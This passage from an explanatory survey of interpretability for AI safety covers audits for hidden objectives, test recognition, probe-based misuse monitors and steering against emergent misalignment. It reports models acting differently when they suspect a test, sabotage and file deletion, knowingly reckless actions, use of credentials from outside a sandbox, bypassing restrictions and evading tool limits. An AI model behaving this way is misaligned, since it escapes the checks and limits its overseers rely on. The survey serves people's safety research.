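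Some of the good behaviour on these prompts therefore depended on the internal signals that the researchers suppressed, but how much is less certain. On the sabotage prompts, "a few per cent" means one or a few of 50 trials. The steered model also deleted files without the reasoning that normally comes before such an act, and Anthropic concedes that steering may have impaired its reasoning. The company also could not rule out that some directions combined test recognition with something closer to ethics, although the wording of the prompt pairs makes this less likely. Even if the directions represent only test recognition, the model was not necessarily scheming to pass, because recognising a test might simply remind it of its principles.

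There is a better case that the model's improvement was partly genuine. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions on about 11 per cent of the honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage prompts, and none of the directions the researchers suppressed raised the finished Sonnet 4.5 to either rate. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was much more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases it then did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. If all the progress in training had come from better recognition of tests, suppressing that recognition should have made the finished model at least as bad as the snapshot.

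Suppressing these directions shows what they can do, so Anthropic also looked at how they vary without intervention. From 1,000 of the snapshot's responses, the researchers excluded those that mentioned a test and checked whether the four original entries could distinguish good conduct from bad in the rest. The entries did only slightly better than chance, so they account for little of why the model behaves well on one run and badly on the next.

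Anthropic concluded that its tests needed to be more realistic and recommended making internal audits a standard part of assessment before release. It still judged Sonnet 4.5 very likely to be among the most trustworthy systems yet released. In a passage Willison quotes about another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the company declined to publish full results for three families of scenarios because the model had so often recognised them as tests.

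It would help to try this kind of steering on a model whose behaviour is already known to depend on recognising a test. Hua, a researcher at the MATS training programme, and his colleagues have trained models to act differently under evaluation. With such a model, an experimenter can check whether suppressing the recognition brings back the behaviour the model shows in use.

### Reading words the model has not written

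The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 had to choose which directions to use, but a newer technique, the Jacobian lens, gives an auditor words to read without requiring her to pick a concept first. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

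For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at one position would alter the final layer at that position and every later one. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_{\ell}$ estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's output step then turns this estimate into scores for words. Averaging over many prompts separates a general disposition to say a word from the activation's use in one particular text. The logit lens skips the multiplication by $J_{\ell}$ and treats an intermediate layer as if it already had the final layer's format, and its results are unreadable in earlier layers.

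When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to alignment evaluations, it showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even where the model had written nothing similar. It sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model was in a test, and ablating the directions for these words could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. They also tried the lens on two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that catered to the biases of the system scoring it, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code.

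These are good leads, and the ablations add causal evidence. But "bias" is a much more useful clue to someone who already suspects the scoring system than to someone who reads it among thousands of other words, as the AuditBench agent's trouble with the programming entry suggests. The lens also covers only single-token concepts in its basic form, its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some relevant computation may never take a form the model could put into words.

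### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic continues to report internal analysis with its releases, still mainly about test recognition. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an estimate, based on internal evidence, that in about 29 per cent of audit transcripts the model considered that it might be in a test but did not say so. It also mentions occasional cases in which the model internally worked out how a grader would judge its answer, with no trace of this in its written reasoning. By June, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, although the effect on its behaviour had so far been modest.

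Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic says its internal analyses indicate that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive as it carried them out. The actions were visible without interpretability, but the analyses added evidence against the explanation that the model had not realized it was crossing a line. This should affect the choice of remedy, since giving the model clearer rules, for example, would do less good.

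The clearest change in Anthropic's overall verdict came in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The stated reason was greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which is evidence from the models' visible behaviour rather than their internals. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, left the assessment at "low". Analysis of the models' internals may have influenced these judgements in ways that the summaries leave out.

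Mythos 5.2, released in November, shows why the Sonnet 4.5 experiment is still relevant. Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in its output than in that of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic admits makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Part of the fall might therefore be because the model recognises tests better. Anthropic lists interpretability among its sources of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts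 and outside testing.

### From planted problems to natural ones

A method that finds planted objectives may not find natural ones, which could be easier or harder to detect. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a model briefly on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that such training changes a small and interpretable part of the model's representations, so simple internal methods can often recover what the examples were about. A behaviour that emerged gradually over the whole of training might not leave such a recognisable change. Tests on planted behaviours therefore probably overstate how well internal tools work, which makes the tools' poor results in AuditBench more worrying.

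Outside tools get an unfair advantage too. The raw-text tool did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which are raw text, and it lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from conversations. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of model better resembles a future model whose problem arose naturally, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many kinds of model.

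On the other hand, a natural problem may be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of example from the company's own testing and daily work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. These actions were all visible in the model's behaviour, but none looks much like a secret objective that an auditor could name in one of ten guesses. Success at AuditBench's task may therefore be weak evidence of an ability to anticipate them.

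One way to narrow the gap is to audit models in which nobody has planted anything. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this with a test based on learning speed. The auditor trains a model to show a suspected behaviour while allowing only a fraction of its weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster, but the test's reliability depends critically on the size of that fraction. The auditor still needs to choose a behaviour to train on, so the test is mainly a way to check existing suspicions.

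### How often does an audit miss a problem?

To rely on a clean audit, a developer has to know how often the method would have found nothing in a model that did have a problem. Call this miss rate $m$. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a serious problem, and $f$ the rate at which the audit raises a false alarm about a harmless one. The probability that a problem remains after a clean result is

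$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 10 per cent and there are no false alarms. The best tool in AuditBench failed in 42 per cent of runs, and with that miss rate a clean result would reduce the probability to about 4.5 per cent. The average tool failed in 78 per cent of runs on the hardest group of models, and with that miss rate the probability would fall only to 8 per cent. Repeating the audit would help with problems that the method sometimes finds, but not with those it never finds.

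Even these figures overstate how well an auditor would do on a real model, because the agent in AuditBench never had to decide whether anything was wrong. Every model had a planted behaviour, the agent knew this from its instructions, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty if the tenth was right. An auditor of a real model would have no known answer to check her ten guesses against, so she would also need to know how often the method flags a harmless model.

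A benchmark also can't measure the miss rate for problems that its designers didn't think of. AuditBench averages over 14 chosen behaviours, and real problems may not resemble them. Biologists face a similar difficulty when they estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and their method partly applies here. Suppose two teams audit the same model independently. One finds 6 problems, the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The estimated total is $6 \times 8 / 4 = 12$. The teams have found 10 different problems between them, so about 2 remain. But the calculation assumes that the teams' chances of finding a given problem are independent. If both use the same tools, they will tend to overlook the same problems, and the estimate will be too low. It also leaves out any problem that neither team could find.

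Developers therefore have to argue from several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning present across most situations. The company bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the details of how it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment, which is the only one of the four that audits the finished model. The report treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately, and acknowledges that it may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk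 was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

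## Can it detect dangerous requests while a model is in use?

An audit before release can't cover everything people will later ask a model to do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack, but some users get round this training. Developers of the most capable models therefore also run a monitor, a program that checks conversations as they happen and can block a reply but doesn't correct the model.

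A second language model can detect dangerous requests by reading and judging the conversation, but it can double the cost of the service if it is about as capable as the model it monitors. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations that the monitored model already computes.

A probe used as a monitor has to give a score that separates dangerous conversations from harmless ones, whether or not the model itself uses the information behind that score. The score has to stay reliable because users will write prompts that are longer than the probe's training examples, in other languages and about other subjects.

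### How a probe scores a conversation

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$z_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and training on labelled conversations sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Suppose the activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The score would be $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, which gives a probability of 82 per cent.

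In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate the computation needed to monitor a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with four billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

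The labels complicate training, because they apply to whole conversations while the probe has to score each token as the model writes. Two conversations may open with the same harmless questions, after which only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would pull the scores for the shared opening towards 50 per cent, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't set off an alarm. They then weight the error at each position by

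$$\omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is very costly. That is the right balance for a monitor that works during the reply, since one alarm blocks everything that follows.

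A monitor also has to turn thousands of token scores into one decision. Averaging them fails when the dangerous part is short compared with the prompt. Suppose 100 dangerous tokens score +10 each and every harmless token scores −1. With 100 harmless tokens around them, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, almost the same as if the dangerous request weren't there.

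Taking the highest score instead creates the opposite problem, because a longer harmless prompt has more chances to score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million scores high, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will set off a false alarm about 59 per cent of the time, assuming the accidents are independent.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tackled this problem for its model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes had to detect requests for help with a cyberattack using only the prompt. This is difficult because a request to attack a system can look very much like a request to defend one, or like ordinary programming work.

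The researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 prompts, using activations from one layer in the middle of the model. To save computing, they left long prompts out of the training set, but they included them in the test set. They made these long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The researchers compared several ways of combining the token scores. An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns which tokens should count for more. A new design, MultiMax, learns several scoring rules and adds up the highest token score from each. For further experiments, the team selected a design that computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so that a short request still counts but a single stray token has less influence. The researchers also ran AlphaEvolve, a system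 in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at methods similar to MultiMax without being given it.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks over several turns missed | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 6.18% |
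| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 2.38% |
| Windowed attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| Best AlphaEvolve probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 0.1% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 0.7% | 3.71% |
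| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 2.04% |

The plain average failed almost completely on long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. The running average caught nearly all of them but raised false alarms on 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The windowed probe avoided both failures without training on long prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts as well gave a slightly lower overall error but required 22 times the resources. No probe did well on every kind of change, and the selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns.

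The table may understate how well linear probes can perform. On public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for an earlier linear method on the same task. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The team attributes the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Better settings might therefore have improved the linear probes' results in the cyberattack tests too, although a probe that averages over 900,000 tokens would still perform poorly.

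In the paper's main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower overall error than any probe, although the text states that one probe outperformed all the language models. That error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. When the researchers counted false alarms fifty times as heavily, the best probe had the lowest error at 0.87 per cent, ahead of Pro at 0.94 and Flash at 1.32. The ranking therefore depends on how heavily a developer weighs each kind of mistake, and the uncertainty is wide. A safer conclusion is that a good probe comes close to a capable language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

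A developer can also combine the two. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } z \le \tau_1,\\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < z < \tau_2,\\ \text{dangerous} & \text{if } z \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

Combining the probe with Flash as the second stage gave a lower measured error than using either alone. Fewer than one prompt in ten went to Flash (the paper gives 8 per cent in one place and about 3 per cent in another). The margins of error overlap here too, so the evidence is stronger for the reduced use of Flash than for the gain in accuracy.

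Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. However, the error rates they report come from test sets, and attacks make up a much smaller share of real traffic.

### When almost every conversation is harmless

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are dangerous, and a probe catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 90 dangerous conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. If a service blocked every conversation the probe flagged, more than 99 per cent of the blocked conversations would be harmless.

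A second check could then flag 95 per cent of the dangerous conversations it receives and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That would leave about 86 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half the alarms would be correct. The second check would read only about 10,000 conversations, or 1 per cent of the traffic, so it could use a fair amount of compute on each.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, but they may well not. A language model could misclassify a chemistry student's question for the same reason the probe does. If the second check confirmed 10 per cent of the probe's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, about 1,000 harmless conversations would still be flagged.

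The second check also can't recover the 10 dangerous conversations that the probe missed. To catch more of them, a developer might lower the probe's threshold so that it flags 98 per cent of dangerous conversations but also 5 per cent of harmless ones. After the second check, 93 dangerous and 500 harmless conversations would remain. The second check is the expensive stage, and it would read five times as many conversations, so the choice of threshold affects cost as well as accuracy.

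The Gemini results show that even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms in real traffic. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts, which would mean 7,000 false alarms per million. Even Flash, at 0.3 per cent, would produce 3,000.

### Anthropic's combined system

Anthropic had been using separate language models to screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of this system added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

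Cunningham and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract such information. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4 per cent of the successful attacks, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much larger than the probe. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions, such as those a chemistry student might ask, more often than the language-model classifiers did.

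Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining two language models. This is probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two language models' scores were with each other. The errors aren't fully independent, although the invented example assumes they are, but reading activations seems to add information that reading the text misses.

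In the final system, the probe scores every Claude Sonnet 4.5 exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then judges those by a weighted average of both scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which recorded decisions without enforcing them.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
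|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate checks of prompt and reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One language model reading both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small language model first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and language model for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe's main benefit is lower cost. In the system with two language models, the small one accounted for about 77 per cent of the cost because it read everything. Replacing it with a probe that costs almost nothing leaves 23 per cent. The share of traffic sent to the larger model also fell, from about 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent, which reduces the total to about 13 per cent of the original cost. This agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

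The evidence for better protection is weaker. In 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. They found five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier system, which used two language models. At that rate, they would have expected one or two in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Determined attackers can evade any of these monitors, and neither company claims otherwise.

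The probe explains only part of the drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The version of the older design that Anthropic rebuilt for this comparison refused only 0.073 per cent of exchanges, and both systems without a probe refused less than the final one. Still, the final system refuses only 500 exchanges per million, and since nearly all real traffic is harmless, its false alarm rate can't be much higher than that. The share of dangerous requests that the system misses in real use is unknown, because nobody has labelled everything it let through.

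### Would a sparse autoencoder do better?

A linear probe combines thousands of numbers that have no individual meaning, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few entries from a sparse autoencoder might avoid this if each entry stands for a real concept. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such probes could detect harmful requests. They trained probes on one set of prompts and tested them on others, including unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous text.

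The plain linear probe was nearly perfect on the changed prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. No single autoencoder entry did as well. Probes using about 20 entries matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but did worse on the changed ones, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This is partly because the autoencoder loses information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its rebuilt activations and compared them with probes trained on the original activations. Using the rebuilt activations lowered the AUROC by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the changed prompts. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

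Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. They tested whether a practitioner choosing among five standard methods would benefit from having sparse-autoencoder probes as another option. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They chose autoencoder probes on 14 tasks, but including these probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance. The probes gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. They also did no better than standard probes in direct comparisons with wrong labels or changed inputs.

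An entry with a convincing label can mislead. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", an entry described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A monitor built on this entry would have seemed accurate and easy to understand as long as people wrote to it only in English.

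Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why earlier work had found an advantage for autoencoders. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the autoencoder probe did better in 2.2 per cent of cases. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the autoencoder probe could use each entry's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. It fell to 8.7 per cent when the standard methods could also use the whole prompt, through an attention probe. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results disappeared after they looked harder for a strong baseline.

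Autoencoders were more useful for checking the training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best autoencoder entries for recognising harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the linear probe, which probably improved its results on new prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find similar flaws, then showed that they could also find these flaws by looking at the text on which an ordinary linear probe scored highest.

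*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, gives further reason to doubt autoencoders. It tests four designs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding the concepts behind them.

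Linear probes may fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example in which the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test pairs 1 with 3. When a network packs more concepts into an activation than the activation has numbers, both linear probes and sparse autoencoders can fail this test. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few dictionary entries separately for each input, recovered all the concepts in the toy example. The example is much simpler than monitoring a commercial model, but real users will also combine subjects that the training examples kept apart. A near-perfect score on new datasets, like the one Smith and colleagues obtained, doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

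## Can it correct behaviour once the cause is located?

A monitor can block a dangerous reply, but it leaves the model unchanged. To correct the model, a developer must find something inside it that she can change to alter the behaviour, on new inputs as well as the ones she studied, without altering much else. An accurate probe doesn't guarantee that she has found it, because an activation can carry information that the output doesn't depend on.

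Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Both are 1 when the model is about to give a wrong answer and −1 when it is about to give a right one, but the later layers use only the first number. A probe that reads the second number will predict every mistake, yet changing that number will correct none of them. More generally, if the later layers compute a score $u^\top h$ from the activation $h$, adding a vector $\alpha v$ changes the score by

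$$u^\top(h + \alpha v) - u^\top h = \alpha\, u^\top v.$$

In the example, $u = (1, 0)$ and the probe's direction is $v = (0, 1)$, so the change is zero at any strength. The later layers of a real model are not linear, but the calculation is approximately right for small changes.

### Choosing a direction and a strength

Steering, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, is the quickest way to find out whether a direction $v$ can be used to control behaviour. Researchers can use an autoencoder entry, a difference between average activations, or a probe's weights as the direction. They can also search for a direction that produces the behaviour they want, which takes more computation.

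Barez and colleagues illustrate the method with a medical chatbot that tells a patient who fainted to go to hospital, then gives in when he says it was probably stress. A developer writes pairs of statements, one about sticking to an honest assessment under pressure and the other about changing it to please the user. She calculates the average difference between the chatbot's activations on the two kinds of statement. Adding this difference to the chatbot's activations as it writes should make it less likely to give in.

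Researchers usually set the strength relative to the typical length of the activations. If that length is 50, a strength of 0.4 means adding a vector of length 20. Researchers often raise the strength until the model's text starts to deteriorate.

Barez and colleagues cite evidence from Tan and colleagues (2024) that steering vectors often work less well on related but different tasks than on the examples used to build them, perhaps because they capture superficial patterns in those examples. Barez and colleagues also report that instructing the model often controls its behaviour better than methods that change its internals. Models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, but a developer should still try them before building a steering vector.

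### Undoing emergent misalignment

Steering has worked well against a side effect of training that Betley and colleagues (2025) called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

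To find the cause, the researchers, who work at OpenAI, compared the model's activations before and after the harmful training. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. For each entry $i$, they calculated the change in its average activation over 44 test prompts:

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{before}}.$$

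They took the 1,000 entries that had risen most and steered the original model towards each one. For the most promising entries, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10 per cent of the answers were incoherent. They kept the ten entries that caused the most misbehaviour. Steering the misaligned models away from each of these reduced the models' misbehaviour. They interpreted the entries only after these tests, by reading the texts that activated them most.

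The entry with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering GPT-4o towards this entry produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and the researchers named the entry the "toxic persona". Several of the others responded to sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters during its original training, including some who would give bad advice. Training on bad advice would then strengthen those characters, including their other behaviour.

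Some entries might rise just because the model was trained on a lot of text about cars or code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with this by comparing the misaligned model with one trained on good examples from the same subject, so that changes due to the subject cancel out.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked instead at the entries whose activity had fallen. The one that fell most is normally very active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it at 0.4 times the typical activation length brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. Every other entry that reduced misalignment made the models less coherent, so directions that control the same behaviour can differ a good deal in what else they disturb.

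Incoherence is a limited measure of that disturbance, because a steered model could write fluently and still have become worse at mathematics or medicine. The results show that steering can remove this misbehaviour without garbling the text, but they don't show how much it reduces the model's general ability.

Ordinary retraining worked about as well. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code. Misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent, which was a single borderline answer. With 120 examples of correct health advice, it fell to 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, although some had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. A developer who only wanted to repair this model wouldn't need a sparse autoencoder or have to steer the model every time someone used it.

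The internal analysis was more useful as a warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, misalignment did not appear in their tests until between 25 and 75 per cent of the examples were bad, but the toxic persona entry became noticeably more active at 5 per cent. A developer watching that entry could have stopped and checked the data while the model still scored zero for misalignment.

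Developers might also prevent fine-tuning from introducing an unwanted trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as malice or a tendency to flatter, computed automatically from a description of the trait. Projecting training examples onto such a vector can identify those likely to teach the trait. Developers can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights as much to produce it. According to Barez and colleagues, this limits how much of the trait the model acquires.

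Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a language model could recognise it, and the training that caused it was short and narrow, like the training researchers use to plant behaviours for audits.

### When steering corrects nothing

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, had no success steering models out of factual errors. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion weights on 500 trivia questions. For each model, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether its answer would be wrong. They then computed the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it at the layer where the probe worked best, just before the model began its answer. They tried three strengths in each direction and counted how many wrong answers became right.

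None did in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. The probes were only moderately accurate. In the five largest models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted whether that answer was right better than the probe did. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC was 0.76 for this probability and 0.66 for the probe.

Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, like the second number in the example above, or steering at one layer and one position may have been too crude. A simpler problem is that the researchers added the same vector for every question, and one vector can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions. At best it could help a model give an answer it already knew but would otherwise have missed. Emergent misalignment is a better target because it is a general disposition, which the same vector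 can shift on every prompt.

The result also needs replication, because a correction rate of exactly zero is suspicious. The models got between 36 and 90 per cent of the questions wrong, and a large enough disturbance would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones by luck. The rate stayed at zero even when the researchers sampled the models' words partly at random, which often changes answers without any steering. The intervention may not have affected the output as intended. Li and colleagues (2023) reported that steering towards truthful answers improved a model's results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the failure may not extend to other methods and tasks.

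### Locating a fact and changing it

If the problem is one wrong fact, a more natural remedy is to edit the weights that store it. The standard way to look for those weights is causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 with an editing method called ROME. The researcher adds noise to a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores the original activations one place at a time to see which MLP does most to bring the answer back.

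ROME changes the output weights $W$ of that MLP by adding a matrix built from two vectors, $\Delta W = ab^\top$. If $x$ is what the weights receive, the new output is

$$(W + ab^\top)x = Wx + a\,(b^\top x).$$

The edit adds the vector $a$, scaled by how well $x$ matches $b$, to push the model towards the new answer. Ideally only the Eiffel Tower would match, but the edit also affects anything else that partly matches $b$. Barez and colleagues report that early methods of this kind substantially damaged models' general abilities.

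The method assumes that the best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this by editing facts at many different layers. The tracing results gave practically no indication of which layer would be best to edit, and edits often worked well in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. This can happen because tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover the original answer, while an edit only has to write something strong enough to override that answer. Many layers can do this, since every layer adds to the same residual stream.

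The finding is still a reason for caution. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat localisation as a useful first step but warn that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. They also report that newer editing methods, such as AlphaEdit, cause much less damage. The improvement came from choosing changes that interfere less with other knowledge, which is a separate problem from finding where a fact is stored.

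Another complication is that the rest of the model may compensate for a deleted component, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a more general version in a model with 7 billion weights, where ablating one attention layer often caused a later layer to contribute more. They called this the Hydra effect. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might have taught the model to cope with missing parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found such self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overcompensated.

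Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the score of a harmful answer. If deleting it causes later components to add 2 points, the score falls by only 1. On another prompt, they might add nothing, and the score would fall by the full 3. A developer therefore has to measure the model's behaviour after the deletion on many prompts, because the head's original contribution isn't enough to predict it.

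### Erasing a concept and keeping it erased

Sometimes a developer wants to remove everything a model knows about a subject. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, developed a method for this called PISCES. It relies on the fact that the output of an MLP is a sum,

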